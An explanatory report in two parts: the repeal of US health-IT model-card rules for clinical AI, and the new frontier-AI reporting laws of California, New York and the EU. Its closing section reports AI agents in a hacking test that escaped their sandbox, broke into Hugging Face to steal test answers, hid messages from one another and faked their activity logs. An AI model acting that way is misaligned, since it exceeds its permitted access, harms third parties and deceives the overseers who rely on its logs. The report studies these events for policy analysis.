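An electronic health record system stores patients' histories, test results and prescriptions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has run a certification program for this software since 2010. The program's 60 criteria cover functions such as sending a patient's record to another hospital, protecting it from intruders and reporting cases of disease to public health agencies. For each criterion, a developer must build a feature to a federal specification, get an accredited body to test it and keep it working in later versions (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*).

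Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in data-exchange programs run by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, so a developer without certification would struggle to sell them a records system. According to a 2022 ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software.

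ONC can therefore change what users see in almost every American hospital by changing one specification, without a new law. A later administration can reverse the change just as widely.

### What the HTI-1 rule required

ONC proposed the model cards in April 2023 as part of a rule called HTI-1, short for "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". The final rule took effect on March 11, 2024, and developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

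The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions". The definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. A score that estimates a patient's risk of returning to the hospital within a month would count. Developers had to explain any such tools they offered, but the rule did not require them to offer any.

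Each card had to give 31 facts about a tool, which the rule called "source attributes". They covered who built and funded the tool, its purpose, the patients it suited, its training data, its performance, its known risks and limits, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain and monitor it.

Certified software also had to let a limited group of users write or revise source attributes, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. A hospital could use this to add its own test results. HIMSS expected a health department AI task force to discuss source attributes for third-party tools, such as those from health systems and outside developers.

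Developers also had to practice risk management (looking for ways a tool could cause harm and reducing them) and publicly disclose how they did so. HTI-1 thus required more detailed disclosure to users than to the public.

ONC designed the cards for organizations as well as for doctors and nurses. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association of people who manage health information, explains that the attributes were meant to help organizations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. This matters because ONC's main argument for repeal was later that clinicians didn't read the cards.

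### How a hospital could use the card for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. A sepsis alert scans hospital patients' health records and warns staff about those who seem to be developing sepsis.

Suppose the model card for such an alert reports that it catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients who don't have sepsis. The developer tested it at large city hospitals, where 6% of patients had sepsis. A rural hospital is thinking of buying it, but only 2% of its patients have sepsis. If the alert works equally well in both places, the results for 10,000 patients would be:

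| | City hospitals in the test | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 600 | 200 |
| Cases the alert catches | 480 | 160 |
| False alarms | 940 | 980 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 34% | 14% |

At the rural hospital, about six out of seven flagged patients would not have sepsis, and nurses might start to ignore the alert. The card doesn't include this calculation, so someone has to read the card, know how common sepsis is locally and see the problem. The hospital's AI committee could then ask the developer to make the alert less sensitive, request a test at a similar hospital or choose another product. A nurse on a night shift would have little use for any of these figures.

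The hospital can also use the card after the purchase. If the alert catches only 120 of the 200 cases in its first year, the hospital can show that the alert missed 40 more than the developer's figures implied. The cause may be a difference in the hospital's patients or in how its staff record data, but the hospital at least knows to investigate.

Concerns about sepsis alerts predate the 2023 rule. The California Department of Justice cites an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, published in 2021, and a 2022 news report that the records company Epic had overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism of faulty alarms.

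When the health department issued HTI-1, it forecast benefits of up to $3 billion over ten years from better prediction of sepsis. Those benefits depend on hospitals reading the cards and choosing better tools because of them, those tools catching more cases, and staff responding in time. If any step fails, the benefits disappear, but developers still pay for the cards.

### The reasons for repeal, and the replies

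ONC published its proposal to remove the cards on December 29, 2025, as part of a broader rule called HTI-5, and took comments until February 27, 2026. On the last day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a letter responding to each of the agency's reasons.

The proposal relied partly on Biden's AI order of October 2023, since revoked, and Trump's January 2025 order telling agencies to review what they had done under it. Bonta replied that a president's instructions do not excuse an agency from justifying its actions, citing recent court decisions. The link to Biden's order is also weak because ONC had proposed the cards six months before Biden signed it.

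ONC said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It added that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with this information.

Bonta answered with the results of an inquiry into bias in hospital algorithms that his office had begun in August 2022. Many California hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how vendors had built the models, and some said vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

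The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals needed the information, but it doesn't show that they used the cards, since it began more than two years before developers had to supply them. Bonta also wrote that providers had told his office they value clear information from vendors, but he gave no example of a hospital that changed a decision because of a card.

He also cited the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership that includes health systems and technology start-ups. In March 2025, about 90% of the more than 150 members who answered its survey rated AI transparency as important. The survey did not measure whether they read AI disclosures, and CHAI's members probably care more about transparency than most hospitals do.

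Bonta also suggested improving the cards if providers found them hard to use, which is a reasonable response to the complaint about time and training. Regulators did something similar for car buyers when they turned data on rollover risk into star ratings. ONC could have tested a one-page summary for clinicians and kept the full set of facts for hospital committees.

ONC also argued that the benefits it had forecast had not appeared. It knew of no published research showing that the cards had improved how health organizations evaluated or used AI. Bonta replied mainly that providers support transparency, which doesn't address the lack of evidence. A better reply is that there had been little time for such research, since developers had been supplying the cards for less than a year when ONC published its proposal. A hospital might spend much of that time choosing a tool, and researchers would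 then need months of patient data to see whether the choice had helped.

The cases of bias in Bonta's letter suggest how the cards might have helped and where they might have failed. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a tool that used health costs as a stand-in for medical need when picking patients for extra care. Black patients tended to cost less because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated how sick they were. A card that described this method might have warned a careful reader. But a developer that saw nothing wrong with using costs might have described the tool as a measure of need, and hospitals would then have had to test its results to find the bias.

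Software developers had a different complaint, calling it "unacceptable" that rivals outside the certification program could sell similar AI without providing the same information. If a hospital compares a sepsis alert built into its records system with one from an uncertified start-up, only the first has to come with a card, and its developer could lose the sale by disclosing weaknesses when the start-up doesn't.

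Bonta answered that certification is voluntary and gives developers a mark of trust, so ONC shouldn't lower its standards to match the rest of the market. The claim that certification is voluntary is weak, since few makers of hospital records systems can do without it. The objection to lowering standards is stronger, because removing the duty treats the two companies equally but leaves the hospital with no guaranteed card for either product. ONC could not solve this problem through certification alone, because the program doesn't bind companies that stay outside it.

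One of Bonta's examples supports the developers' complaint. Researchers led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical center, tested leading AI platforms on psychiatric cases. Two language models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the case did not. Doctors can use such platforms outside certified software, where HTI-1 would not require a model card.

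The last argument was that the requirements slowed innovation. Developers had to build screens to display the facts, keep them up to date and review their risk management regularly. This work is a bigger burden for a small company than for Epic. Bonta objected that ONC had considered developers' costs but ignored those of hospitals, which have their own legal duties to avoid discrimination and need facts from vendors to meet them. He also argued that transparency can speed up innovation by making test results easier to share and giving hospitals more reason to trust new tools.

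Much of the cost depends on whether the developer has already tested its tool properly. If so, it has many of the 31 facts and mainly has to write them up and display them. Otherwise, completing the card may require expensive new testing, but a hospital would want to know that the tests were missing.

### Did anyone measure whether hospitals used the cards?

ONC doesn't appear to have arranged to count how often people used the model cards. HTI-1 did require certified software to let users export feedback on decision-support tools, including the action taken, the user, the date and the location. These records can show that a doctor dismissed an alert, but not that a committee read about the tool before buying it. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* also describes new metrics on how certified software supports care, but they don't appear to cover source attributes.

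No published study seems to have measured use either. The nearest evidence is *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a hospital guide on AI governance. It lists the source attributes among the documents a hospital should require before accepting a clinical AI tool, and says that several major academic medical centers have adopted the model card as their standard format, including for tools they build themselves. The guide treats the 31 attributes as mandatory for hospital-built tools too, which probably overstates a rule aimed at software developers. Its claim about medical centers suggests that the cards influenced some hospitals, but it doesn't show how many, or whether any rejected a tool as a result.

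Counting clicks on the cards would have been easy but misleading. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a five-person AI committee. If the committee reads a card once and rejects a dangerous tool because of it, the card has served its purpose, but the software records at most five readers and 2,000 people who never looked. A survey would have worked better if it had asked hospitals which tools they had considered in the past year, whether they had read the cards and whether the cards had changed a decision.

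The lack of evidence is therefore a weak basis for judging whether the cards were useful. It also doesn't show that they were worth their cost, and supporters of the rule could have collected examples during 2025. Hospitals and researchers had as much reason as ONC to find out, and more direct access to the people who might have read the cards.

A state or hospital that challenges the repeal could raise this gap in court. Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant data, and a challenger could argue that ONC treated its own failure to collect data as proof that nobody read the cards. But the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own studies. ONC would also argue that the benefits in HTI-1 were a forecast and that it may change its mind when a forecast doesn't come true. A court might still ask whether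 one year was long enough to judge the forecast.

### The final rule of October 2026

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule removes the risk-management requirements and the duty to display source attributes for predictive tools and keep those attributes up to date. The decision-support criterion remains in reduced form.

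According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but maintained that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It added that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Gayed reports two further reasons: ONC had seen no benefits large enough to justify the cost, and the duty fell on a fairly small group of developers.

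This answer largely fails to address the commenters' point. A card that doctors ignore can still help the committee that decides whether doctors get the tool. ONC had mentioned administrators in its proposal, but it had no figures on what they did with the cards.

ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which is roughly the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever at a 7% discount rate. The estimate covers the entire rule, including many changes unrelated to AI, so it can't be compared directly with the $3 billion forecast for sepsis. According to Pennic, ONC expects developers to face no new continuing costs. Hospitals that still want the information in model cards will have to spend time negotiating for it, and the estimate of developers' savings doesn't include that work.

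The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026. Developers still formally have to supply the cards until then, so a hospital that wants to keep the current ones as a record should save them before that date. Some of the rule's other changes start later, one of them in 2030. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled the change to decision support for the first possible date and the removal of a family health history criterion for January 1, 2027.

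### Why security rules survived and model cards did not

ONC kept most of the certification criteria it had proposed to cut. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, revised seven and left 19 unchanged. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes this as a significant retreat from ONC's proposed overhaul. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the office also postponed its decisions on information blocking, which means unreasonably restricting access to health data.

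The largest change concerned the 13 privacy and security criteria, which ONC had proposed to remove but kept after most commenters objected. Health-care providers warned that without the criteria, they would have to check software for these protections themselves, and that developers might drop the protections to save money. According to Gayed, small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

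ONC also kept its basic requirements on usability and quality management but weakened at least one of them. Developers previously had to test their designs with users in a laboratory, but they will be able to attest instead that they followed a safety-focused design process. ONC could have considered a similar compromise for the model cards, such as requiring developers to keep supplying the facts but not to build a special screen for them.

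Gayed, whose investor newsletter promotes the stock of the records company Oracle, defends treating security and model cards differently. He thinks security should remain a federal matter because buyers can't easily verify it, while the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. But buyers can't easily verify a model's training data either, as California's hospitals had complained, and a rural hospital has no more power to demand test results than encryption. The providers' argument for the security criteria therefore applies almost unchanged to the model cards.

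The number of objections doesn't explain the difference, because most commenters opposed both cuts. One plausible explanation is that hospitals had depended on certified security functions for years, whereas the model cards had existed for only one year when ONC proposed to remove them. Another is that security failures are easier to see. A hospital usually learns eventually that someone stole its patients' records, but it may never learn that a sepsis alert missed patients whom a better one would have caught.

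Politics probably mattered too. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC partly justified removing the cards by citing the White House's policy of deregulating AI. There was no comparable campaign against passwords and encryption. ONC also wants certification to focus on data exchange. Its *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes the changes as a way to rebuild the certification program around FHIR, a standard that lets different health software share data. Model cards don't serve that purpose, but neither do most security functions, so that focus can be only part of the explanation.

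The software industry's position is less clear. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records systems, welcomed several changes in the final rule and ONC's decision to drop some proposals that worried its members. Its statement didn't mention model cards. Companies that already meet a criterion sometimes benefit from it, because it stops cheaper rivals from leaving the feature out. Makers of certified records systems had little reason to see model cards this way, because uncertified rivals never had to supply them.

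The outcome only partly supports the expectation that organized readers will protect a disclosure rule. Hospitals were able to object, and their arguments worked for security but not for the model cards. The outcome fits better with the expectation that a rule is most at risk in its first year or two, before readers can point to a benefit from it.

### What hospitals can still rely on

The federal nondiscrimination rule, issued under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, still bars health-care providers from discriminating against patients on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use variables that measure these traits. Bonta argued that the model cards were a critical tool for finding this out. Without the cards, a hospital has to ask each vendor, because the nondiscrimination rule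 doesn't provide the 31 facts.

That rule also covers much less than the cards did. The tool in the *Science* study was biased because it used costs, so checking only for variables such as race would have missed the problem. A sepsis alert that works equally badly for every group might raise no question of discrimination.

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device and can review its safety before it reaches the market. But many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside this review, according to Nonalgorithmic. Of the two replacements ONC suggested for the cards, only the nondiscrimination rule applies to those tools.

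State law may also make hospitals responsible for the results of tools they can't inspect. In early 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta advised that health care providers may violate state law if they double-book a patient because software predicts that this "type of person" is likely to miss an appointment. The University of California San Francisco had found that such a tool double-booked patients from marginalized groups more often. A hospital that buys a similar tool could face a legal claim and still have no right to see what data the vendor used.

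Contracts can replace much of what the federal requirement provided. A hospital can require vendors to disclose the 31 attributes as a condition of purchase and again with every update. It can also ask for more than HTI-1 did, such as a test on its own patients or a refund if the tool performs worse than promised. Large hospital systems should be able to negotiate such terms fairly well, since vendors want their business. A small hospital will more often have to accept the vendor's standard contract. It might do better by buying through a group or copying the terms a larger system has negotiated.

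Voluntary labels, such as CHAI's model card, are the other replacement. By the time of Bonta's letter, 36 health systems had used the card, including Kaiser Permanente, UMass Memorial and the University of Texas Health System. A shared format saves each hospital from writing its own questions, and vendors may fill it in once for many customers. It can also cover products from companies outside the certification program, which HTI-1 couldn't.

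A vendor with poor results can decline to fill in a voluntary card. Some employers in New York City withheld hiring audits that the law required them to publish, which suggests that some vendors will. Consumer-protection law gives hospitals limited help. It can deter vendors from making false claims on a card, but it doesn't require them to publish one. In 2024, for example, Texas reached a settlement with a health-care AI developer that the state's attorney general had accused of making false claims about its products.

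Hospitals can also learn from records of how AI tools perform in use, and the government's experience shows the value of keeping them. Medicare is testing AI in six states for prior authorization, the approval of treatments before it pays for them. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. Nonalgorithmic reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share rose to 84% after human review.

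Human reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Software can be designed to pass doubtful cases to people, so this isn't necessarily an error rate, but it shows how much human review mattered. The vendors also receive part of the savings from denials. A hospital can keep the same kind of record for a sepsis alert by noting every warning, what staff did and whether the patient had sepsis.

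Hospitals get such records only after they have started using a tool on patients, whereas a model card can reveal problems beforehand. The records also take staff time. From December 28, federal certification will no longer require developers to monitor a predictive tool after its release, so a hospital without the staff to monitor it may not notice when it gets worse.

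## Reporting laws for frontier developers passed during the rollback, 2024 to 2026

While other governments were cutting AI disclosure duties, California and New York passed new ones for frontier developers, and the EU kept its own on schedule. These laws require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a regulator. In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems, but California's emergency office concluded that the state's new law did not require a report.

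### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have made frontier developers hire outside auditors every year, keep a way to shut a model down, and assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

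OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it could miss a small model used dangerously and burden a large one used harmlessly.

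Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The state would let companies choose how to manage risks, because they know most about their models, but would make them disclose what they do and give outsiders ways to check it. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener used these recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the expanded bill as a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

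SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and gave developers 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53, and late amendments narrowed its whistleblower protections (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

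Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. He presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes him conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough".

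### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

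The law concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

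A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company has to review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

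Each company decides what its framework promises, since the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. It is nearly impossible to catch a company breaking a promise of "appropriate testing," unlike a promise to test every model for biological risks before release.

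When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in the system card they already publish, which describes a model's tests and limits. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

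Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
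2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Cal OES's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

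Large developers also have to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are the law's main source of information about models that the public can't use yet. A company that did no assessment would have nothing to summarize, though it might be violating its own framework.

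The state's public-records law does not apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must instead give legislators a yearly report that totals the incidents it has reviewed without identifying the companies involved.

The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles who notice a problem don't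 get these rights, but older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its release report can't be fined under it.

SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirement by following a federal standard. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to follow it violates California law. Since guidance documents qualify, California could in effect make a voluntary federal standard binding on companies that choose it. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, Cal OES must withdraw the designation, and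 the state requirement applies again. This protects incident reporting against a federal rollback better than simply deferring to federal rules would. But the federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state could lose its own source of information.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

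The amendments replaced much of the June bill with California's terms. The bill covered developers according to how much they spent on computation. The final law uses the $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties and has lower penalties, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final law instead requires them to explain how they manage such risks. Fisher Phillips calls the final law narrower and less punitive than what the legislature first passed.

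New York's law, like California's, places some duties on all developers above the computing threshold and more on large ones. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing risk, according to Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York adds requirements on incident response and on disclosing who owns the company. According to CIO Dive, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, compared with 15 days in California.

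New York also created an office for these rules inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write detailed rules. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. New York may therefore be able to ask for fuller reports without passing another law, as long as its rules stay within the statute.

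Illinois has since adopted a third law of this kind, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

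The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. These providers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

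France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023 and preferred codes of conduct. The final Act sets binding duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before releasing it in the EU. The public gets summaries at most. EU officials therefore receive more before a release than California's do, but the American laws make more of the material public.

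The Code also replaces "undue delay" with deadlines. Companies have two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, their fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must follow up as they learn more.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

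The three regimes differ most in the size of their penalties and in how quickly companies have to report:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Published for everyone | Safety framework; report at each release | Safety framework; other risk documents | Summary of training data |
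| Sent to a regulator | Incidents and internal-use summaries, to Cal OES | Incidents and ownership details, to the Department of Financial Services | Incidents, to the AI Office; also frameworks and model reports under the Code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

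For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum EU penalty is €600 million. A $1 million penalty would barely matter to such a company, although a public lawsuit might.

### Why some developers backed disclosure

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law would require little change from Anthropic, since the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, as stated in SB 53's findings. It would also hold competitors to the same practice. Anthropic argued that without such a requirement, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

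OpenAI was more reluctant. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the US government. Legislators accepted much less. Their law lets companies substitute compliance with federal standards only, and only for the incident reporting requirements. A year later, after its models had hacked another company, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

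The request may be sincere, because an incident at one company damages trust in all of them. It also serves OpenAI's interests. OpenAI had already published a good deal about its incident, so a broader reporting duty would mostly require its competitors to do the same.

The strongest opposition to the New York law came from technology investors. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the act. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless welcomed the version Hochul signed and called for federal legislation. By then, the act had become similar to a California law that both companies already had to follow, so preparing a second document would cost them much less than the first.

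In Europe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it thought went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

Supporters of limited regulation see SB 53's narrow scope as its main strength. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and gives lawmakers the information they need to write better rules. The group thinks rules should respond to demonstrated risks. This approach is sensible for a technology with few agreed safety standards, but it depends on companies' reports containing evidence of those risks.

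### What companies have done so far

Companies have mostly met the simplest duty, which is to publish a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all done so, most of them before the law required it. It is much harder to tell whether they follow their frameworks.

The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. Under the framework, that rating calls for special measures to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign of these measures. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

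The complaint shows one benefit of SB 53. Before 2026, an outsider who thought a company had broken a safety promise could only criticize it, but now the attorney general can sue. The dispute also shows the weakness of letting companies write their own rules, because a company that writes an ambiguous rule can defend the reading that suits it.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She may have been too pessimistic about the public documents, but neither she nor anyone outside the state government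 can easily check the confidential ones.

Published frameworks are also only one part of transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project by academic researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the drop came from new questions and newly added companies. The scoring ended before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show what the law has changed. SB 53 also doesn't cover many of the areas where developers scored worst, such as training data and how people use the models.

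### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

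Hundreds of agents built on these models took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

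The first three kinds of incident under SB 53 clearly do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth, a model that deceives its developer, could apply, and its definition has three parts.

The first is whether the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public information did not settle this, since the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a fuller account. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are strong evidence of deception, whatever one thinks about an AI system's intentions.

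The second part excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would escape and mislead their developer, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

The third part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena thought the link between this limited breach and mass injury or damage was weak. But the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe the law lists. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the incident showed a higher risk of the same conduct on a larger scale.

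But Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, California's emergency services office, testified on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He testified before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true in general, but it doesn't explain which part of the definition this hack did not meet.

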